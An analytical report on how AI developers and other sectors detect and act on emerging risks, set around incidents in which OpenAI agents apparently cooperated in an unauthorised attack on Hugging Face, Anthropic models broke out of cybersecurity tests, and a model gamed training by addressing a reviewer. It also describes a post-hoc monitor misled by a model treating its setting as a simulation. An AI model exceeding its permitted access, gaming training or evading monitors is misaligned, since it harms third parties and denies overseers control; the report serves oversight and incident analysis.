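A company may overlook a risk because none of its staff have thought of it, or it may fail to act on a risk that somebody has already described or seen happen. More foresight could help with the first problem. The second requires someone responsible for the risk, a way to pass on bad news, and someone with the authority to stop a test.

Before late May, OpenAI's main failure seems to have been not imagining what its agents might do. By 27 June, responders knew what the agents were doing, but OpenAI failed to act and the test continued. It is harder to say which failure applies to the team that saw the behaviour in late May, because it may not have understood what the behaviour could lead to.

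Even the early failure was only partly a failure of imagination, because OpenAI knew most of the relevant facts. AI researchers have long known that models look for shortcuts to a good score, and OpenAI had studied the problem for about a decade. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The creators of the cybersecurity test have also said that some of its tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. An impossible task gives an agent a strong incentive to look for another way to succeed. Someone who put these facts together might have predicted cheating, though perhaps not cooperation among hundreds of agents.

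Anthropic's failure was mainly one of action, and only partly one of imagination. The company says that its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents, and that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. But it had already described milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness in public documents about its models. Checking that a test is properly sealed off is also routine work that does not require imagining a new danger.

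Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the security team began a company-wide effort in early April because it saw that the use of agents was growing faster than the company's defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. This is the strongest example of protected time at any of these developers, although the time was for security and not for finding unlisted risks.

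The effort began three months before the July discoveries, in the same month as the earliest of the three breaches, but it did not prevent the breaches. "What this work missed was evaluations", Anthropic wrote, especially those that other organisations ran. The security team correctly predicted the danger but expected it to appear first elsewhere. Most successful forecasts are probably imprecise in a similar way, so unlikely places are worth checking too when doing so takes little effort.

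### Whether another structure would have done better

A foresight unit at OpenAI might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Even if the unit had written a memo in April about agents that cooperate without permission, the on-call staff on 27 June would still have needed to know about it and to have good grounds for stopping the test. A clear rule for stopping might have been enough without the memo. The incident is therefore consistent with a need for either a foresight unit or a clear stopping rule.

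Comparing the two companies is not useful either, because their tests, models and outside partners differed as well as their team structures. In July, OpenAI still had its central Preparedness team, while Anthropic had brought its Frontier Red Team and social researchers together in one institute. Their agents' unauthorised actions surprised both companies.

Incidents are also a biased sample, because dangers caught in time rarely make the news. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that it was learning to game its training. Although the signal was weak, they discarded three days of work and changed the training within the same run. The public knows about this only because Anthropic mentioned it six months later in a post about its failures. Perrow's objection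 to accident research applies here too.

A developer that searches more thoroughly for incidents will also look worse. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year. One searches all its records and discloses eight, while the other checks a sample and discloses two. The first appears four times as dangerous, although its search is much better. The table has one entry for Google and three for Anthropic, covering five breaches, but these counts are weak evidence of which company has better control of its agents.

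The record also omits false alarms. As with the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, how much blame the staff involved on 27 June deserve depends on how many similar reports had turned out to be harmless. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. If the logs also included warnings that staff dismissed, they would allow a fairer comparison of ways to organise the search for risks than any collection of disasters.

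### New rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's most important change is that responders who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they did not think they had to stop it. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause the test after a similar alert if it were classed among the most severe and they could not show in time that it was false.

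By 26 August OpenAI also required monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. For models of Astra's class, the rule also covered every other use with tools. Other changes were still planned, including automatic shutdown when nobody answers an alert and a full list of who must respond to what. It is unclear how many of these OpenAI had completed by December, but it had at least introduced its procedure for researchers to report misaligned behaviour to senior leaders.

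The 30-minute rule will work only if false alarms are fairly rare. People who have to interrupt expensive research every night for false alarms will soon become quick to find harmless explanations. Similarly, human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed automated monitors' correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false.

Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests, and paused higher-risk training for several weeks, while it built new controls. If an agent tries to leave a test, one of these controls blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards must now commit to practices such as confirming before each test that it is sealed off and that the task is solvable. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its internal and external cybersecurity tests.

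In Anthropic's checks, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the earlier breaches. A second set, which examines records afterwards, would have missed the breach that worried the company most, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as a simulation. In a simulated version of that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, so Anthropic still needs someone to detect these actions.

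### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and assess it independently. According to the news agency ANI, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic acted first, by giving the AI evaluator METR access to its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees may publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of how models work.

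METR's earlier terms were weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but neither did so nor redacted anything. A company's formal right to interfere is therefore a poor guide to how much it actually interferes, as a later case also suggests. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators state their main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. McCandlish argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster, but acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

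ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that this assessment was a separate project from the embedded evaluators. It therefore does not test the new arrangement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation of the breaches is separate from both. Anthropic had agreed to an initial eight weeks for the investigation and to give METR access to staff and to records from outside the period of the breaches. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December.

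OpenAI's main step towards meeting Altman's pledge so far seems to be the access it gave METR and three other outside organisations in November. Whether this fully meets the pledge depends on how closely those organisations work with OpenAI's staff and what they are allowed to publish.

| Question | OpenAI's incident responders before the attack | OpenAI's responders under the new rules | METR's team at Anthropic |
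|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Detect and handle security incidents | Handle security incidents and misaligned behaviour | Assess models, safety practices and risk management |
| Protected time | None described | Round-the-clock cover for severe alerts, but none described for looking ahead | Six people, with no reserved hours described |
| Models and data | Security alerts, but no monitoring of the models' reasoning in these tests | Alerts based on models' reasoning and actions | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see |
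| Decision rights | Advised on stopping a test; could take software offline | Can end an experiment, and should pause it if in doubt after a severe alert | None described; can publish without approval |
| Reporting | Leaders of incident response | Safety, security and research teams, with details still in development in August | The public |

An evaluator working inside OpenAI in late May might have met the team that saw the agents' messages, and would have had no stake in a launch or test result. But six evaluators can read only a tiny part of what a large developer's agents do, so they would depend mostly on employees to tell them where to look.

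### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It is unclear how far the companies had got by December in appointing auditors or setting up committees.

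The committee would change little at OpenAI, because the company's board already had a Safety and Security Committee. That committee could not respond in June to a warning that had not reached even the leaders of incident response. An external auditor might have been more useful if the audit had taken place before the attack and covered how alerts were handled. But an auditor who received only a summary from senior managers would not have learned about the messages, because the managers did not know about them either.

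## What foresight units have achieved in other sectors

For decades, companies and governments outside AI have paid people to look ahead, long enough for researchers to compare some early warnings with later events. This evidence is better than anything AI developers have published about their own efforts, but there is little of it. Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues wrote in *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice* (2020) that nobody had yet tested how well horizon scans influence policy, research and spending.

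### European companies from 2008 to 2015

*Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) compared how well large European companies looked ahead in 2008 with how they performed in 2015. Of the 467 companies invited, all with annual revenue above €100 million, 135 took part and 83 gave usable answers. At each company, a manager in a field such as innovation, market research or foresight answered 35 questions about the company's practices and 10 about its business environment.

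The questions on practices covered three activities. "Perceiving" means noticing signs of change, "prospecting" means working out what they imply, for example by writing scenarios, and "probing" means trying something new, such as a prototype or a research project. Rohrbeck and Kum rated each activity from 1 to 4 and took the lowest rating as the company's foresight maturity. A company that was excellent at perceiving and prospecting therefore got a 1 if it rarely acted on what it learned. OpenAI would have scored badly on this measure in June 2026, when staff noticed that agents were exchanging messages and let the test continue.

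Some companies need less foresight than others. Rohrbeck and Kum scored the complexity and volatility of each company's environment, took the higher of the two levels as its need for foresight, and compared that need with the maturity of its foresight practices.

| Group | Maturity compared with need | Share of companies in 2008 | Average profitability in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 36% | 16% |
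| Neurotic | Higher | 16% | About 10% |
| Vulnerable | One level lower | 48%, together with the "in danger" group | About 10% |
| In danger | At least two levels lower | Included in the 48% above | About 9% |

The average profitability was 12%, so the vigilant companies were about a third more profitable than average. Their market value had grown by 75% over the seven years, compared with 25% for the whole sample. The neurotic companies had lost 6% of their value. This might suggest that managers can worry too much about the distant future, but the figure may depend on very few companies, because only about 13 were neurotic in 2008 and Rohrbeck and Kum had market values for only half of all the companies.

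### Why the company study does not prove cause

Rohrbeck and Kum tested whether well-run companies simply do more foresight and also make more money. They looked at profits in 2008 and found that the best performers at that time were less well prepared than the worst. This counts against the simplest version of that explanation, in which good management should have improved preparedness and profits at the same time.

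Between 2008 and 2015, 40% of the vigilant companies moved up in their industry's ranking, compared with 9% of the others. Some of that rise could be ordinary recovery, since companies that do badly in one year often recover somewhat whatever their managers do, and 2008 was the year of a financial crisis. But recovery alone would bring a group back to the average, and the vigilant companies ended above it. They made up 63% of the top performers in 2015 and only 24% of the weakest. Foresight may have caused this, or the cause may have been something that accompanied it, such as managers' willingness to invest during a crisis.

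The comparison of rankings also used a small sample. A single company made up 5% of the vigilant group, so that group had only about 20 members, and two or three lucky products could have changed the result noticeably. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15% as significant instead of using a standard statistical test.

The study has 2015 profit figures for only 70 of the 83 companies. If some of the missing companies had gone bankrupt or been bought, leaving them out could make foresight seem less useful than it was, if they collapsed because they never looked ahead, or more useful, if they relied entirely on a wrong forecast. The ratings also came from the companies' own managers, some of whom worked in foresight.

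Rohrbeck and Kum wanted further studies with larger samples that also accounted for earlier profits and research spending. Later summaries can sound more certain. The World Economic Forum (2023), for example, writes that the two researchers "were able to measure the impact" of corporate foresight. Their study measured a difference between groups of companies, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

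Even a proven effect on profit would be weak evidence that foresight units improve safety. One successful company in the study noticed growing interest in organic food and merged with a producer of organic chocolate ingredients. One car maker used scouting teams in Silicon Valley, Asia and Berlin to find out what young drivers would want. An AI developer could use the same skills to predict that people will become attached to a friendly chatbot, and treat that attachment as a reason to sell one.

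### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

Shell's scenario group is the best-known foresight unit in business. Pierre Wack, a French planner, led its work in the early 1970s, when oil was cheap and demand had grown steadily for years. Most oil companies planned for this to continue. Wack's group looked at what the producing countries wanted. Some already earned more from oil than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave more of it in the ground. Meanwhile, Western Europe, Japan and the United States were becoming more dependent on the producing countries.

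In 1972 Wack's group presented Shell's top managers with scenarios in which oil producers restricted supply and the price rose sharply, probably by the middle of the decade. It also concluded that oil would stay cheap and plentiful only if several miracles happened at once. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut their output, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. The group had understood why producers might act and what would follow, though it had not predicted the war.

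Shell's managers did less with the warning than the popular account suggests. In two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, Wack wrote that the scenarios interested managers but failed to change behaviour in much of the company, and that at most about a third of its important decision centres were acting on them. He concluded that a scenario has to change how managers see the world, and that giving them a well-argued description of the future is not enough. His account is fairly credible on this point because it doesn't flatter his own group.

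In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario group after Wack, popularised the larger claim that scenarios helped turn Shell from one of the weaker big oil companies into one of the strongest. Being prepared may well have helped Shell react faster than its rivals. But the main accounts come from people who worked on the scenarios, Shell's rise could have had several other causes, and nobody can know how the company would have done without Wack. Successes are also more likely to be published, because a planning group that prepared its company for the wrong crisis has little reason to write about it.

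Wack's question about miracles may be more useful to AI developers than Shell's success. Before the Hugging Face attack, someone at OpenAI could have asked what would have to be true for hundreds of agents to stay within their limits while working on tasks that might be impossible. Every test environment would have to be sealed, all shared software would have to be free of exploitable flaws, and no agent could look for a shortcut. A manager who would have dismissed a prediction of an attack might still have noticed that these conditions were unlikely to all hold.

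### How conservationists choose their topics

In 2006 US President George W. Bush announced a programme to expand biofuel use, and the European Union soon adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed how these policies could affect the environment. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that this failure led to the first global horizon scan for conservation in 2009. The scan is now annual and lists 15 little-known issues each year.

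Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues (2014), in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, give the numbers for one year's scan:

1. The 20 core participants collected suggestions, with help from at least 349 other people, and wrote short descriptions of 81 issues.
2. Each participant scored every issue from 1 to 1,000. An issue scored highly if it was poorly known and likely to have substantial effects on the environment.
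3. The group kept the 35 issues with the best average rank and added eight others, four of which they had left out of the first round by mistake.
4. Two participants who had not suggested an issue investigated it and judged how likely it was to become prominent.
5. The participants met to discuss all 43 issues, then scored them again in private. They published the top 15.

Several details of this procedure protect weak signals from the usual meeting dynamics. The person who suggested an issue could not be among the first three to speak about it. Private scoring lets a junior participant disagree with a famous one. In the usual version of the method, non-experts investigate each issue, because the organisers hope they will have fewer preconceptions and expect the experts to speak up anyway.

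Sutherland and fellow conservationists found that participants drift towards important but already well-known issues, even when the exercise is meant to find new ones. About 70% of entrants to OpenAI's 2023 competition likewise stressed persuasion, which was already well known. To counter this drift, the conservationists ask each participant whether they have heard of an issue, and drop those that most people know.

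The whole exercise has an annual budget of £9,000, which presumably excludes most of the participants' time. Cost is therefore a poor reason for an AI developer never to have tried one.

### What became of the first 15 issues

In 2019 Sutherland and others published a review of the 2009 scan. They summarised what had happened to each issue, counted how often scientific papers and news articles mentioned it before and after the scan, and had experts score how much its importance had changed.

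Five of the 15 issues had clearly grown in importance, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Six had developed moderately, three had not emerged, and one had had little effect. Sutherland and Ockendon write that "almost all" the issues had increased in importance, which is a generous description of 11 out of 15. The reviewers included people who had run the scan.

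Some items on a list of plausible issues will come true even without special insight, as with Google DeepMind's report on AI assistants. The reviewers therefore also used a 2010 survey that asked conservation organisations whether they had heard of the issues. Of those surveyed, 77% had not heard of microplastics and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. This makes the result more impressive, because the scan had picked out issues that mattered later and that most professionals did not yet know about.

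The review did not examine what the scan had missed. Sutherland and colleagues say that this still needs research, and the scan for 2014 had already suggested measuring success by whether the share of emerging issues that go unidentified falls. The omission matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 new issues became important to conservation in the ten years after the scan. If the scan had named 11 of them, about three quarters of its list would have been right, but it would have missed the other 29.

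Scanners can also identify an issue without foreseeing its most relevant consequences. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that, before the Covid-19 pandemic, the same organisers' 2020 scan had named the risk of diseases passing from animals to people. But the organisers had not considered how such a pandemic would affect conservation, which was the consequence that mattered most for their work.

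Flagging an issue that then fails to appear is not always a mistake. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) looks back at the issues that the global scan flagged in 2016. One was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which international agreements have partly prevented. Counting only the harms that occurred would make this look like a poor forecast, although preventing the harm could be the best possible outcome of a warning.

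A fair score would therefore need at least four figures: how many listed issues became important, how many of those were unfamiliar at the time, how many important issues the list left out, and how often somebody acted to prevent a listed harm. Tracking the rejected suggestions would also help. In the scan for 2014, the group published 15 of 81 suggested issues. If the other 66 turned out to be just as important on average, the scoring and discussion did not help the group pick the more important issues.

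### A scan with clearer answers

Peyton, Rorke and colleagues had an easier task in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (2026), because an invasive species either arrives in a country or does not. In 2013, experts considered 591 species not established in Great Britain. They chose and ranked 92 that might arrive within ten years, establish themselves and damage native wildlife.

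By the end of 2022, 31 of the 92 species had arrived. These were 12 of the top 20 (60%) and 19 of the other 72 (26%), so a government that could prepare for only 20 species would have done well to choose the top 20. The list also supported contingency plans and helped to refine systems through which the public reports sightings, such as Asian Hornet Watch.

A species was more likely to arrive if it had reached Britain before, whether or not it had settled, or if it was already present in many nearby countries. This is useful but not very surprising, and *Trouble on the horizon* objects that many exercises of this kind are not horizon scanning. It defines horizon scanning as looking for the political, economic and technological changes that will shape future invasions, whereas listing particular species mostly collects near-term information. The objection is partly about words, but it does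 identify a limit, since experts who rank known species can tell a government what to watch for at the border and still overlook a new trade route.

A correct prediction also does not show that anybody prevented harm. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, argue that people who manage invasive species seldom compare the results of their policies with what would have happened if they had done nothing. An AI developer that counted its forecasters' correct predictions would also lack this comparison.

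### From an oyster farm to a new import rule

A scan used by Australia's government led to a rule change. Since 2006 the government has used the International Biosecurity Intelligence System, which searches news, research, blogs and social media for signs of disease in animals, plants and sea life. Some search terms name a particular disease. Others are as broad as "outbreak" or "dead", so the system can pick up a problem that nobody has identified yet. Registered users, many of them experts, promote important articles and demote unimportant ones. The system produces a daily email digest and up to five briefs a week on major issues.

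Sutherland and colleagues describe how it picked up a report of oyster herpes virus on a British farm that had bought used equipment from a French oyster farm where the disease had struck. Analysts then learned that businesses closed by the virus were selling their equipment to buyers in other countries. In response, the Australian government changed its policy and began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

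This case includes all four steps from a weak signal to a changed rule: the system found a report, analysts worked out that second-hand equipment could carry the virus, and the government took responsibility and changed the rule. The analysts' step was probably the hardest. The report of sick oysters in Britain gave Australia nothing to act on until they linked it to the trade in used equipment. The case does not show that the rule kept the virus out, since infected equipment might never have reached Australia, but cleaning used equipment is a small burden compared with an outbreak.

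The global conservation scans provide a less direct example. According to Sutherland and colleagues, US regulators working on food safety rules learned that "sterile farming" could harm wildlife partly because the 2012 scan had listed the practice. Their evidence includes a personal communication.

| Question | Shell's scenario group | Global conservation scan | Australia's biosecurity system |
|---|---|---|---|
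| Mandate | Describe possible futures for the oil business | Find little-known issues that could affect conservation | Detect pests and diseases early |
| Protected time | Scenarios were the group's main task | A yearly exercise and meeting; participants have other jobs | Continuous searching, with filtering by registered users |
| Models and data | Oil markets and the interests of producing countries | Participants' reading and contacts | News, research and social media |
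| Decision rights | None; it advised managers | None | None described; the government decides |
| Reporting | Top management | A published article | A daily digest and briefs for the government |

None of the groups in the table could order a decision. The Australian analysts had the most direct access to someone who could, and they recommended a specific action to that person. Wack's group had access to the company's top leadership but found that many of the managers below were not acting on its work.

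### Advice on who should coordinate

IRGC's 2015 guidelines recommend a cycle of five steps: exploring the present and possible futures, developing scenarios, choosing a strategy, carrying it out, and reviewing how the risk and the decisions turned out. The "conductor" they propose keeps this cycle going and makes sure that a risk that doesn't clearly belong to anyone still gets an analysis, an owner and a review.

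The International Organization for Standardization published its own guidance on emerging risks, ISO/TS 31050, in 2023. It applies ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to these risks and connects them with resilience, the ability to cope with a shock that nobody foresaw. ISO 31000 makes top management responsible for assigning roles and authority but leaves the structure to each organisation. This flexibility suits a standard meant for organisations as different as hospitals and banks, but it also lets a company follow the guidance without naming one person who must follow up an unusual report. IRGC's conductor is therefore the more useful idea for AI developers.

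The British government's 2013 Day Review recommended that scans look beyond current political terms, concentrate on specific subjects, draw on outsiders and produce short reports. It also recommended that the people who use scans in their decisions champion them. Sutherland and colleagues could not tell how far departments had followed this advice.

None of these documents supplies evidence that its preferred structure prevents harm. They are mostly careful accounts of what experienced people consider sensible.

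### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer could adopt the conservationists' procedure fairly easily. It could collect suggestions from staff and outsiders, score them in private, ask who has already heard of each one, and keep a dated list that includes the rejected ideas. Outsiders could take part in the early rounds without seeing an unreleased model. The final discussion would need people who know what the next model can do, so the company, unlike the conservationists, could not make everything public.

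Species often reached Britain after they had spread in nearby countries, and a problem at one AI developer may well appear at others later in a similar way. Anthropic found three breaches within two days of starting to look for the kind of incident that OpenAI had disclosed. A developer could search its own records whenever a competitor reports an unfamiliar problem. This would take little effort, but it can't find a danger that appears at that developer first.

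The biggest difference between AI and these sectors is the pace of change. If developers release major models about every 110 days, the seven years between Rohrbeck and Kum's two measurements would cover about 23 releases, and the ten years before the conservation review about 33. A developer that waited that long to judge its foresight unit would learn only how well the unit had understood obsolete models. It could instead score the unit's forecasts every few months. Fast change helps here, because a forecaster at an AI company can learn from twenty predictions in the time a conservationist waits for the result of one.

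Fast change also leaves less time to act. Shell's managers had about a year between the 1972 scenarios and the oil shock, and many still did not change course. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting of the agents' messages and the attack on Hugging Face. An annual list or a quarterly report would probably have arrived too late, so a developer also needs something closer to Australia's daily digest, read by someone who can stop a test.

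It is also harder to identify an AI risk and date its arrival than it is with a beetle, because people may argue for years about whether a chatbot made somebody dependent on it. A team would have to decide in advance what to count, and accept that the measure will miss part of the harm.

Finally, the companies in Rohrbeck and Kum's study, like Shell, were mostly looking for changes that would cost them money or earn it, so they had good reason to listen to a reliable forecast. When an AI model harms people who are not its developer's customers, or helps an attacker break into another company, others bear much of the loss. A foresight unit judged by profit will therefore tend to look for different things from one judged by the harm it helps avoid.
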